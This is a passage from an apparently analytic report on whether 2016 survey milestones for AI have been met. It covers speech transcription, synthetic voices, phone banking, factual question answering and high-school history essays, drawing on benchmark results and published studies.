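These benchmarks show that a system's accuracy in a quiet room is a poor guide to its accuracy when the speaker is across the room. Neither benchmark tests human listeners, so they don't show whether machines do worse than people at that distance. People also mishear more in noise. In de Oliveira's experiment, their accuracy was almost ten points lower on the noisy recordings than on the clean ones.

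Error rates also differ between groups of speakers. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues found that five commercial recognisers got 35% of words wrong for Black Americans and 19% for white Americans. Whisper makes fewer errors overall, but *Accented sentence and word recognition* found that it still did worse on Mexican-Spanish accents than on American ones. *EvolveCaptions* (2025) reports that recognisers consistently do worse on the speech of deaf and hard-of-hearing people, partly because developers train most commercial models on fluent speech from people without disabilities.

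The milestone concerns a different gap, the one between the machine and a human listener. People also make more mistakes with accents they don't know, so a system could meet the description while transcribing some speakers much less accurately than others. It would fail only if people understood those speakers better than it did.

On the lenient reading, transcription was met by the end of 2022, when the Whisper paper appeared, a little over a year before the aggregate forecast. This agrees with both graders. It is also consistent with *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which counted only two of the 2016 milestones as achieved by January 2022, both of them games. On the strict reading, transcription was met in February 2024, when Kim and colleagues showed a system equalling human listeners on accented speech in noise. That is almost exactly when respondents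 expected it. A grader could dispute the strict verdict by also requiring a range of native regional accents, or parity in a room with echo.

### How often synthetic voices fool people

Developers usually evaluate synthetic speech with a mean opinion score, the average of listeners' ratings of how natural each clip sounds on a scale from 1 to 5. For *CodecMOS-Accent* (2026), for example, 25 listeners from a crowd-sourcing company each rated 784 clips, a mix of real recordings and speech from 15 text-to-speech systems. The milestone instead depends on whether a listener can tell synthetic speech from a real recording, and someone might give two clips the same high rating and still know which one a machine made.

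Machines came close to people early by this measure. In December 2017, Google's Tacotron 2 scored 4.53, compared with 4.58 for professional recordings, though raters who compared the two directly slightly preferred the human. In 2022, a Microsoft team led by Xu Tan reported that listeners had no significant preference between its NaturalSpeech system and a human reader, but the reader was a volunteer audiobook reader and the clips lasted no more than about ten seconds.

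In later experiments, researchers asked people directly whether a voice was real. In 2023 Kimberly Mai and colleagues at University College London played real and synthetic clips, in English and Mandarin, to 529 people. The listeners spotted 73% of the fakes, and hearing examples of fakes first helped only slightly. In 2025 Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid tested voice clones, which are imitations of a particular person's voice made from a recording. Their listeners judged a clone and the original to be the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised an AI voice as AI only about 60% of the time.

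Nadine Lavan and colleagues, also in 2025, played short clips of 80 voices, half of them human. Participants judged 62% of the real voices to be human, 58% of the clones and 41% of the voices that software had created without copying anyone. Listeners like these would correctly identify 62% of real voices and 42% of clones, so with equal numbers of each they would be right about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For ordinary listeners and short clips, the best clones were close to indistinguishable from people by 2025.

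### From short clips to an expert judging a passage

The listeners in these studies were members of the public, but the milestone specifies an expert. An audio engineer or a casting director would notice things that most people don't, such as breaths in odd places or the same intonation in every sentence.

Longer recordings also make the task harder for the machine. Suppose an expert has a 2% chance of noticing a flaw in any one sentence, independently of the others. The chance of noticing at least one flaw in $n$ sentences is

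$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^n$$

which is about 10% for five sentences and 87% for a hundred. The same system could pass on a paragraph and fail on a chapter. A long text also calls for decisions that a single sentence doesn't, such as how a character should sound, or which word to stress given what happened two pages earlier. A system that reads well sentence by sentence can still get these wrong.

The description specifies only "a written passage", which could be a paragraph. On a lenient interpretation, the milestone was met in 2025, the year respondents expected, because Lavan's results make it plausible that a leading lab with a year to work on one voice could fool an expert for a paragraph. This is a judgement call, and a grader who pictured an audiobook chapter could reasonably reject it. On a strict interpretation, the milestone was unmet in mid-2026, since these experiments tested neither expert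 listeners nor long passages. A small study could settle the question by asking a few dozen voice directors to distinguish a machine's reading of a page from an actor's.

### Automated telephone service

A phone banking system has to understand callers, reply in a pleasant voice and handle their requests. The milestone's examples are helping a customer order a replacement card and explaining part of the bank's website. The system must do this without annoying callers more than a person would.

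In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 call-centre jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The bank workers' union replied that call volumes were rising, and that the bank was offering staff overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that it had not properly considered its needs and withdrew the job cuts.

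The number of calls a bot keeps away from staff is a poor measure of its quality, because it includes calls where the customer hung up in frustration as well as calls where the bot solved the problem. Better measures are whether customers have to call again about the same problem and how satisfied they are afterwards.

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company with a banking licence, published figures of this kind for its assistant, which ran on OpenAI's models. Klarna reported that the assistant had handled two-thirds of the company's customer service chats in its first month, that customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents, that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%, and that customers finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11. The figures cover typed chats. Customers could ask for a person, so staff plausibly got the harder cases, which would make the averages hard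 to compare. In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive said that its focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting human agents again.

Controlled experiments assign customers at random, so neither bots nor humans systematically get the harder cases. In 2019 Xueming Luo and colleagues reported an experiment in which more than 6,200 customers of a Chinese financial company received sales calls from either a bot or a human. When customers didn't know they were talking to a machine, the bot sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the bot disclosed this at the start, purchases fell by about 80%. The calls were tightly scripted, though, so these results may not apply to callers with unusual problems.

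Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel published a much larger experiment in 2025. About 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs had a first interview with either an AI voice agent or a human recruiter, and human recruiters made the hiring decisions in both cases. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers. About 5% of them ended the interview because they were talking to an AI, and the agent had technical problems in about 7% of cases. The experiment shows that a machine can hold a useful phone conversation, but an interviewer, unlike a phone banking operator, chooses the questions and doesn't have to solve the other person's problem.

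Tests of one-off requests mostly use simulated customers. In τ²-bench, a benchmark from the customer service software company Sierra, a language model plays the customer. The system under test has to follow company policy and make the right changes to the customer's records. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 completed 96.7% of the telecoms tasks but only about 63% of the airline ones. The conversations are typed, so they leave out noise, interruptions and accents, and a simulated customer is a poor guide to how annoying a real one would find the system.

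On the strict reading, the phone banking milestone had not been met by mid-2026, because none of these deployments or experiments compared a machine with human operators on ordinary banking calls and measured both the outcome and customers' annoyance. On the lenient reading it was also unmet, though narrowly. The separate abilities existed, and a leading lab might have combined them within a year, but the two finance companies that relied on automation for customer service both partly reversed that decision. The aggregate date of 2024 was therefore too early, and respondents to the fixed-probabilities form, who had been highly confident of success by 2026, were furthest off.

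## Answering factual questions

Three of the survey's milestones are about answering questions, and AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* gives examples of each. A system has to beat an expert with internet access on easily searched factoids, such as "How many species of lizard can be found in Great Britain?", and on open-ended questions, such as "When does home insurance cover roof replacement?" It only has to give good answers to unsettled questions, such as "Is the thylacine extinct?" The survey's aggregate forecasts were 2023 for factoids and 2026 for the other two.

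Levermore judged that systems had met all three milestones by February 2023. Alexander dated all three to 2022 and credited ChatGPT. But the milestones for factoid and open-ended questions require the system to find its answers on the internet, and ChatGPT couldn't search the web when it came out.

### Memory and search

A language model can answer a question from memory, using what it retained from its training text. This works well for facts that many documents repeat and badly for obscure ones, and it can't work for anything that happened after training. When memory fails, the model often produces a plausible wrong answer, called a hallucination. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026) found that the leading models have stored nearly all the facts they were tested on but have trouble recalling many of them.

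With a search tool, the model instead writes a query, reads the pages it finds, perhaps searches again, and answers from what it has read. The reader can check the sources, and the model no longer needs to have memorized the fact. It can still pick a bad source or misread a good one.

The factoid and open-ended milestones let both the system and the expert search, so scores from memory understate how well a system would do on them. ChatGPT could not search in 2022, which rules it out on the strict reading but matters much less on the lenient one, since OpenAI had already built a model that could browse the web.

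### WebGPT against people with the same browser

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of GPT-3 with a text-only browser. At each step the model received the question, the current page and a summary of its earlier actions, and issued a command, such as to run a Bing search, click a link or quote a passage. It then wrote an answer from the quotes it had collected.

The team trained the model on about 6,000 examples of people using the browser and about 21,500 comparisons in which people chose between two answers. In the best version, it wrote 64 answers to each question, and a second model, trained to predict people's preferences, picked one.

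The test questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, so they resemble the survey's open-ended questions more than its factoids. One was why society decided that certain words were "bad". Judges preferred WebGPT's answer to one written by a person using the same browser 56% of the time, counting a tie as half. They preferred it to the forum's highest-voted answer 69% of the time, but Nakano and colleagues consider that comparison less meaningful, partly because many questions on the forum get only a few low-effort answers.

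Freelance contractors, most of whom had a degree, wrote the competing answers and spent about 15 minutes on each question. They weren't experts on the topics, and their text-only browser probably made them slower than an ordinary one would have. The judges, who were also contractors, checked whether each claim was supported by a reliable reference or was common knowledge, but did not research for themselves whether it was true. Pairs of judges agreed 73% of the time, so a 56% preference is a narrow win.

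WebGPT did worse on questions written to trap people who hold common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time, below human performance. When asked whether a person who dreams of something and makes a wish will succeed, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. GPT-3 with a cautious prompt avoided such errors by replying "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions, while WebGPT almost always attempted an answer.

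So by the end of 2021 a leading lab could roughly match educated non-experts at researching and explaining something.

### Factoid scores with and without search

OpenAI's SimpleQA is the standard test of short factual answers. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). Paid trainers wrote its 4,326 questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010, each with a single short answer. A second trainer answered each question independently, and the team kept only questions on which the two agreed. Trainers also had to discard any question that four OpenAI models all answered correctly, so the scores are a poor guide to how models do on ordinary questions. From memory, the best model at launch got 42.7% right. GPT-4o got 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong, and declined to answer only 1%.

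Even some of these questions turned out to have disputed answers. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner set of 1,000, *SimpleQA Verified*. They first cut duplicates (the original had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded) and balanced the topics. They then removed 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions (12%) because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed. The survey's own lizard question has the same problem. Great Britain has three native species, the common lizard, the sand lizard and the slow worm, but introduced wall lizards also breed there, so an expert could defend either "three" or "at least four".

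The table shows the best score on each of four tests.

| Test | From memory | With search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA (2024) | 42.7% at launch (o1-preview) | 97.1% in 2025 (DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, self-reported) |
| SimpleQA Verified (September 2025) | 55.6 at launch (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | search not allowed |
| FACTS (December 2025) | 76.4% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 83.8% (Gemini 3 Pro, on different questions) |
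| AA-Omniscience v1.1 (October 2026) | 68% (Claude Fable 5.1) | search not allowed |

The 55.6 is an average of the model's percentage correct on all questions and its percentage correct on the questions it attempted. Scores in different rows aren't comparable, because each team picked questions that were hard for the models of its time.

Search helps weaker models most. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 systems from memory and with search. Scores ranged from 15.8% to 76.4% from memory, and over a narrower range, 60.0% to 83.8%, with search. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% from memory and 73.2% with search. The two tests used different questions, so the gap isn't a clean measure of what search adds, but OpenAI also reported a large gain on SimpleQA in March 2025, when a version of GPT-4o got 90% right with search and 38% without it.

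There is some reason to doubt DeepSeek's 97.1%. According to LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, developers reported all 44 SimpleQA scores it lists and nobody has verified any of them. The questions and answers have also been public since 2024, so a model that searches the web might find the answers. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page mentions a suspicion that one model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct, had already seen that test's questions.

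### Invented answers and declined ones

Developers have made very different choices about whether a model should decline or guess when it doesn't know an answer. When Epoch AI put the 1,000 questions to models without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models that guessing carries no penalty, and the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%. This change tests knowledge more fairly, but it hides how often a model invents an answer in normal use.

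*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, tests models on 6,000 questions covering 42 topics, collected from academic and industry sources. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer doesn't lower it. The company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page also gives a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly.

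These figures are enough to work out how the leading systems behave. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and left about 10% unanswered or only partly answered. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. If $c$ is its percentage of correct answers and $w$ its percentage of wrong ones, then

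$$c - w = 54, \qquad w = 0.11\,(100 - c)$$

which gives $c \approx 59$ and $w \approx 5$. Gemini knew less than Claude, or was less willing to guess, but gave less than a quarter as many wrong answers.

### Comparisons with people who could search

None of these benchmarks compares systems with subject experts, but some studies compare systems with people who had web access.

SimpleQA incidentally provides one such comparison. To check the answer key, Wei and colleagues had another trainer answer 1,000 of the questions, and an automatic grader marked 94.4% of the answers correct. They reviewed the other 56 by hand and traced 15 to grader mistakes and 28 to flaws in the questions or the key. The trainer was at fault in only 13, giving seven incomplete answers and six that contradicted the trainer's cited source. Perplexity, an AI search company, reported 93.9% for its research tool in February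 2025, about the same as the trainer's score. Because around 3% of the key is wrong, DeepSeek's later 97.1% is close to the highest score a perfect system could expect.

People fall behind language models when the answer is hard to find. For OpenAI's BrowseComp, published in April 2025, trainers wrote questions whose answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check. Other trainers gave up on about 71% of the questions after two hours of searching, while OpenAI's Deep Research tool solved about half.

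But the milestone compares the AI with an expert, and expertise can matter more than search. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, people with doctorates in the subject score 65%, according to Artificial Analysis, while skilled non-experts reach only 34% even with web access. An expert with a browser is therefore much harder to beat than WebGPT's contractors, at least on hard questions.

Two studies from 2024 used such experts. In September, Michael Skarlinski and colleagues at FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, tested a literature-search system called PaperQA2 on multiple-choice biology questions whose answers appear only in the body of a research paper. The system got 66% right and biologists with internet access got 68%, a difference too small to be meaningful with so few biologists. The system could decline to answer, and when it did answer, it was right 85% of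 the time, compared with 74% for the biologists.

In November, Akari Asai and colleagues published OpenScholar, which searches 45 million scientific papers and writes an answer with citations. Experts in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine compared its answers with those written by other experts. They preferred OpenScholar's answers 70% of the time when it ran on GPT-4o. They preferred GPT-4o's answers only 32% of the time when it ran without the search system, and GPT-4o alone invented 78% to 90% of its citations. This experiment comes closer than any other to the description of the open-ended milestone, and the result depended almost entirely on search.

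### What audits of everyday assistants found

The assistants that the public uses look much worse in tests by journalists. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem, including missing or misleading sources, in 45% of the answers, and major inaccuracies in 20%. The study's headline finding, repeated by the data graphics site Voronoi, was that assistants misrepresented the news 45% of the time. Gemini did worst by a wide margin, mostly because of poor sourcing.

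Citations were also the weak point in a test by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism in March 2025. Its researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, which a person could find by pasting the excerpt into Google. The tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong, usually without expressing doubt.

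Chatbots that search the web more don't always repeat fewer falsehoods. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, prompts ten leading chatbots with false claims circulating online. In August 2024 the chatbots repeated the claims 18% of the time and declined to answer 31% of the time. A year later they never declined, and repeated the claims 35% of the time.

These audits aren't a fair measure of feasibility. The broadcasters used free versions, news changes quickly, and NewsGuard chooses topics where false claims are common. None of the three had experts answer the same questions. But they tested ordinary products on the kind of questions people look up every day, and errors weren't rare.

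### Better on average and still wrong

A system can beat an expert on average and still give more wrong answers. Suppose an expert answers 94 of 100 questions correctly, gets one wrong and admits to not finding the other five. A system answers all 100 and gets 97 right. Wei and colleagues suggest scoring such cases by subtracting a penalty $p$ for each wrong answer:

$$\text{score} = \text{correct} - p \times \text{wrong}$$

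If a wrong answer does $p$ times as much harm as a right answer does good, the system scores $97 - 3p$ and the expert scores $94 - p$, so the expert scores higher when $p$ is above 1.5. The system is better for a pub quiz, but most people would want the expert to judge whether a plant is poisonous.

Whether a system is "better" at factoids is also hard to test, because it can only tie an expert who gives the one right answer. The system can do better only by making fewer mistakes over many questions, and experts make few mistakes on easy ones. If the expert errs on 1.3% of questions, as the SimpleQA trainer did, and the system on 0.5%, each would have to answer about 2,200 questions for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test would also need an answer key with far fewer errors than SimpleQA's.

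The descriptions also use the phrase "any" question. A strict grader could fail a system for a single invented answer, while a lenient one would read the phrase as a typical question on any topic.

### Have systems beaten the searching expert?

On the lenient reading, systems met the factoid milestone in early 2025, about a year and a half after the survey's aggregate forecast date. By then PaperQA2 had tied with biologists on questions much harder than the survey's, and Perplexity's tool had roughly matched a human searcher on SimpleQA. Levermore's and Alexander's earlier dates are defensible if WebGPT and ChatGPT together already showed what a lab could do on easy questions. On the strict reading, the milestone remained unmet in mid-2026, because nobody had published a test against experts who could search the web across a wide range of topics, and systems were still inventing answers.

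On a lenient reading, OpenScholar met the milestone for open-ended questions in November 2024, about a year and a half before the aggregate forecast of 2026. On a strict reading, this milestone is also unmet ten years after the survey, because OpenScholar's questions came from four sciences, while the survey's examples include home insurance and dimming lights.

Respondents had expected AI to beat experts on factoid questions more than two years before open-ended ones. The order probably reversed because experts make few errors on easy factoids, which leaves little room to beat them. An explanation can always be more complete, and judges tend to reward completeness.

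### Questions that nobody has settled

The milestone for unsettled questions has no standard of comparison and doesn't refer to the internet. Whether language models have met it depends on what counts as a "good" answer and who decides.

In April 2023 John Ayers and colleagues published a blind comparison using 195 questions that people had posted to a Reddit forum where verified doctors reply. Licensed health professionals judged the doctors' replies against ChatGPT's on quality of information and empathy, without knowing which was which. They preferred ChatGPT's in 79% of evaluations, and rated 78% of its replies good or very good, compared with 22% of the doctors'. The doctors were volunteers who wrote about 50 words on average, compared with ChatGPT's 211, so the study didn't compare ChatGPT with doctors at their best. Many of the questions had a settled answer.

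Later that year, Piers Howe and colleagues asked about 400 members of the public to compare ChatGPT's and the columnists' replies to 50 advice column letters. Participants found ChatGPT's replies more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful. However, they were judging tact and common sense more than facts, and people can like a wrong answer.

OpenAI's HealthBench, from May 2025, has more careful criteria. It contains 5,000 health conversations, some chosen because the evidence is uncertain, and doctors listed what a good reply to each should include or avoid. Doctors who could use the web but not AI wrote replies that scored lower than the models' replies. When OpenAI showed doctors the replies of its April 2025 models and asked them to write better ones, on average they couldn't improve them. OpenAI built both the test and the models, and a model did the grading. Doctors also don't normally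 write long chat messages, so the comparison favors the models.

One of the survey's examples is "How safe is seeing a chiropractor?" A good answer would explain that about half of patients feel sore after spinal manipulation, and that serious injuries are rare. It would add that the main worry is a torn neck artery, which can cause a stroke, and that estimates of the risk range from about one in 20,000 treatments to one in several million. It would also explain that the range is so wide because neck pain can be the first symptom of a tear, so some patients may already have a damaged artery when they visit a chiropractor. A large Canadian study in 2008 found that strokes of this type were about as strongly associated with visits to a family doctor as with visits to a chiropractor.

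The facts in such an answer are easy to find, and health professionals had already rated most of ChatGPT's replies as good. On the lenient reading, systems therefore met this milestone by April 2023, three years before the aggregate date and only a few months after the dates Levermore and Alexander gave.

The strict reading requires a public test in which qualified judges approve of answers to unsettled questions. The chiropractor question would be an awkward choice for such a test, because a neurologist and a chiropractor might disagree about which answers are good. OpenScholar's questions are a closer match than the medical ones because they ask for a short review of what researchers have found, as does another of the survey's examples, "What causes the demographic transition?" Experts preferred the system's reviews to their colleagues', and the milestone's description doesn't say "any",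 so success in four sciences is enough. On the strict reading, systems met the milestone in November 2024, though a grader who wanted a test on publicly controversial topics could reasonably wait for one.

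## Writing a high-school history essay

Grace and colleagues defined this task as writing an essay that would get high grades in a high-school history class and get past plagiarism detectors. Their example question was how the whaling industry affected the industrial revolution. Respondents' combined forecast for this milestone was 2023, 2026 or 2036, depending on the form of the question and the method of averaging.

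The description doesn't define a high grade. Nearly anyone would count an A as one, and a bare pass shouldn't count, but a B is debatable.

### Early marks for GPT-3 and ChatGPT

The Next Web (2021) reported one of the first marked tests, run by the education website EduRef. A panel of professors set questions on US history, research methods, creative writing and law, and marked anonymised answers from GPT-3 and from undergraduates and recent graduates. GPT-3 got a B-minus for its history essay, on American exceptionalism, while two people got a B and a C-plus. EduRef had helped GPT-3 by trimming its output for length and repetition and picking the better of two drafts.

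The next marks were much higher. *The Death of the Short-Form Physics Essay in the Coming AI Revolution* (Yeadon, Inyang and colleagues, 2022) tested a November 2022 version of GPT-3 on the exam for a Durham University module on the history and philosophy of physics. One question asked whether there was a scientific revolution in 17th-century Europe. The team made ten submissions, each with five unedited answers of about 300 words. Five markers gave them an average of 71%, the same as the module's usual average and just above the 70% that British universities require for a first-class mark.

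That result has some weaknesses. The markers had no student scripts to mark alongside the machine's, and Yeadon and colleagues don't report whether the markers knew who had written the answers. The team also rephrased the questions, and could get varied answers on medieval science only by suggesting names such as Aquinas or Buridan, which a weak student might not know.

School-level tests of the first ChatGPT gave more modest results. In *How Smart is ChatGPT?* (2023), a test by the student newspaper Harker Aquila, a history teacher read ChatGPT's answer to an old US history exam question, knowing a machine had written it. He passed it, finding the content largely correct and the order a bit odd. Education Next gave ChatGPT writing tasks for a range of grade levels and did not edit the output. ChatGPT passed at every level and did best on tasks for younger children, but at the upper levels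 it was "a solid B or C student".

### GPT-4 and the history exams

OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 includes results for Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college credit. The exams are scored from 1 to 5. GPT-4 got a 5 in US history, which put it in the top 11% of candidates, and a 4 in world history. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, got a 4 in both.

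OpenAI's AP exam results look like the most relevant, but they don't isolate the essays. AP exams combine multiple-choice questions with written answers, and Herbold, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues (2023) point out in *A large-scale comparison of human-written versus ChatGPT-generated essays* that OpenAI published only the combined scores. One or two contractors marked the written answers, but OpenAI did not report how well they agreed. OpenAI also gave the model a structured template and an example of a good human answer.

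In the AP US History exam, multiple-choice questions carry 40% of the marks, short answers 20% and two essays 40%. Suppose a 5 requires 75 marks out of 100. A candidate with full marks on the multiple-choice and short-answer questions would have 60 and need only 15 of the 40 essay marks. GPT-4 probably wrote better essays than that, but its 5 doesn't prove that it did. GPT-4 got only a 2 in both AP English exams, which also rely heavily on essays.

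### ChatGPT's essays against students' essays

Herbold and colleagues also ran their own test, using 90 topics from an online forum where high-school students post English essays for feedback. They asked ChatGPT to write an essay of about 200 words on each topic, once with GPT-3.5 and once with GPT-4. Then 111 German secondary-school teachers marked the essays from 0 to 6 on seven criteria, without knowing who or what had written each one.

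| Criterion | Students | ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT with GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Topic and completeness | 3.58 | 4.24 | 4.54 |
| Logic and composition | 3.64 | 4.29 | 4.64 |
| Expressiveness and comprehensiveness | 3.42 | 3.90 | 4.23 |
| Language mastery | 3.90 | 5.03 | 5.25 |
| Complexity | 3.72 | 4.20 | 4.60 |
| Vocabulary and text linking | 3.78 | 4.41 | 4.81 |
| Language constructs | 3.80 | 4.47 | 4.73 |
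| Overall | 3.69 | 4.36 | 4.68 |

GPT-4 beat the students on every criterion, though its essays were about a quarter shorter. Its lead was largest on language, where the students were at a disadvantage because none was a native English speaker. But it also led by almost a point on how well the essay covered the topic, which is harder to explain by the students' English.

The teachers were in a training session on ChatGPT, so they knew to expect some machine-written essays. They also had only 30 minutes for six essays, enough time to judge prose and structure but not to check facts.

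These were general argumentative essays, so facts mattered little. One topic was whether students should learn to cooperate or to compete, which anyone can write about from general knowledge. Herbold and colleagues found that invented facts were not a problem in this setting, but a teacher could not count on that in history essays.

### Evidence in a history essay

The marking scheme for the AP US history long essay gives one point for the thesis, one for historical context, two for specific evidence and two for analysis. A fluent essay with no names or events therefore loses two of the six points on evidence alone.

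ChatGPT had this problem with the survey's own question. In 2023 Levermore asked it for a 1,200-word essay on whaling and the industrial revolution. The essay was less than half that length and named no person, company or port. It also left out the most direct connection, that factories used whale oil to lubricate their machines. A history teacher he knew gave it 5 out of 9 on the scale for British 14- to 16-year-olds, a strong pass, and thought it might deserve a 6. She praised the grammar and structure, but wanted deeper analysis and details such as key figures or companies. She said she knew nothing about the topic, so her mark is a better measure of the writing than of the history.

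Devereaux (2023), in *Collections*, his blog on ancient and military history, argued that such gaps arise because the model has learned which words tend to go together but has no knowledge of the things they refer to. He expected the technology to disrupt teaching less than people thought.

GPT-4 did better a few months later. For Slow Boring's *ChatGPT goes to Harvard*, Maya Bodnick, a Harvard undergraduate, asked eight professors and teaching assistants to mark essays that GPT-4 had written for their courses. She told them that either she or the AI might have written each one. According to The College Fix's *ChatGPT aces Harvard freshman writing courses*, the essays got three A's, an A-minus, a B, a B-minus and a C. One of the courses was on presidential history. However, Bodnick had left out citations, the part of a history essay that GPT-4 was most likely to invent, and asked the markers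 to ignore their absence.

Models invent fewer references now that they can search the web, according to *Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 review. In *Can I Do Better Than AI*, published in 2026, researchers had ChatGPT write a 3,260-word medical literature review. They checked all 42 references and found them correct, though they thought parts of the review lacked depth.

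### Marking studies from 2024 to 2026

Later studies with human markers found that machines wrote good essays, but not outstanding ones. In *AI-generated Essays* (2024), expert raters from the GRE, an admissions test for American graduate schools, scored 200 essays from each of several models without knowing that machines had written them. The models' average scores were between 4 and 5 out of 6, and newer models generally did better. On the GRE's scale, a 4 is a competent analysis and a 5 is a generally thoughtful and well-developed one.

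The Durham physicists also repeated their experiment, this time with student work for comparison. In *Evaluating AI and Human Authorship Quality in Academic Writing through Physics Essays* (2024), five markers graded 60 submissions, half from students and half from GPT-4, without knowing which were which. GPT-4 averaged 65.7%, a good mark but not a first, and its marks had a similar spread to the students'. This was about five points lower than the older GPT-3 had scored in 2022, so either the earlier markers were generous or these were strict.

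The most impressive score is also the least trustworthy, because the model that wrote the essays also marked them. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 20 essays for the Estonian school-leaving exam, then gave the full 27 marks to 19 of them and 26 to the other. It was also more lenient than human markers on 764 real student essays, giving an average of 18.2 compared with their 13.95. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on marking 67 essays by Italian psychology students. The models' marks agreed poorly with the human marks, and even with the same model's marks on a second attempt.

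No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have had people mark history essays by the latest models. These models would probably get higher marks than GPT-4 did, since they have learned more facts and can look up the rest.

### How plagiarism checkers work

In 2016 a plagiarism detector was a program such as Turnitin, which compares a student's text with a store of web pages, published articles and earlier students' work. Vendors keep the details secret, but the basic method is to cut the essay into short overlapping runs of words and look up each run in an index of the store. The result is a percentage:

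$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{words in matching runs}}{\text{words in the essay}}$$

A 1,000-word essay with a copied 70-word passage would score 7%. Teachers usually check what matched, since quotations and book titles match too.

A language model rarely produces long passages that match a stored document, because it builds a text one word at a time and usually has several reasonable words to choose from. If it had three equally good choices at every step, a run of ten words could come out in $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, ways, and a run of thirty in about 200 trillion. Only stock phrases and famous passages that the model has memorised are likely to match.

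Turnitin gave the ten Durham submissions similarity scores of 5% to 10%, with an average of 7%, and Grammarly's checker gave them an average of 2%. The only text either program highlighted was the exam questions. *On the Educational Impact of ChatGPT* (2023) reports that Nassim Dehouche had shown even earlier that GPT-3 could write academic papers that passed plagiarism checks. If "plagiarism detectors" means programs that look for copied text, language models passed this half of the milestone before ChatGPT came out.

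### Detectors of AI-written text

An AI-text detector has no source document to look for, so it estimates from the writing itself how likely it is that a machine produced it. GPTZero, which appeared soon after ChatGPT, started with two measures. The main one is perplexity, which is low when a language model would have found it easy to predict each word from the words before it:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

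Here $N$ is the number of words and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the $i$th word. If every word had a one-in-four chance, the perplexity would be 4. Language models favour probable words, so their writing tends to have low perplexity. The other measure, burstiness, reflects how much unusual words cluster together, which they do more in human writing than in machine writing. Other detectors are neural networks trained on labelled examples of human and machine text.

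Detectors can miss machine text or raise a false alarm about human text. OpenAI released its own detector in January 2023 and withdrew it that July. It missed 74% of machine text and had a false-alarm rate of 9%. If 100 of 1,000 essays were machine-written, it would catch 26 of them and wrongly flag 81 of the 900 written by students. Turnitin added a detector in April 2023 and estimated that it missed about 15% of machine text and had a false-alarm rate below 1%. At those rates, it would catch 85 of the 100 machine-written essays and wrongly flag fewer than nine of the others.

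AI-text detectors are more likely to wrongly flag simple writing, because its word choices are easier to predict. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes how Stanford researchers ran seven detectors on essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of the essays. They were also easy to fool. When the researchers had ChatGPT write 31 college application essays and then rewrite them in more literary language, no detector caught more than 13% of the rewritten essays, although some had caught all of the originals.

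Detectors have improved, at least on unedited text. In the Durham group's 2024 study, the best of five tools, ZeroGPT, classified 98% of the essays correctly with no false alarms. ZeroGPT was also one of the seven detectors in the Stanford test, so its accuracy depends heavily on who is writing. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested several commercial detectors and found that the best, Pangram, had false positive and false negative rates close to zero. Pangram remained accurate even on text run through software for disguising machine writing.

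Teachers are worse than good software at telling ChatGPT's essays from students' essays. UC San Diego's *ChatGPT Tricks Teachers* tested high-school teachers on pairs of essays, one by a student and one by ChatGPT. The teachers correctly identified the ChatGPT essay about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the more confident teachers did no better.

### Machine-written answers in real exams

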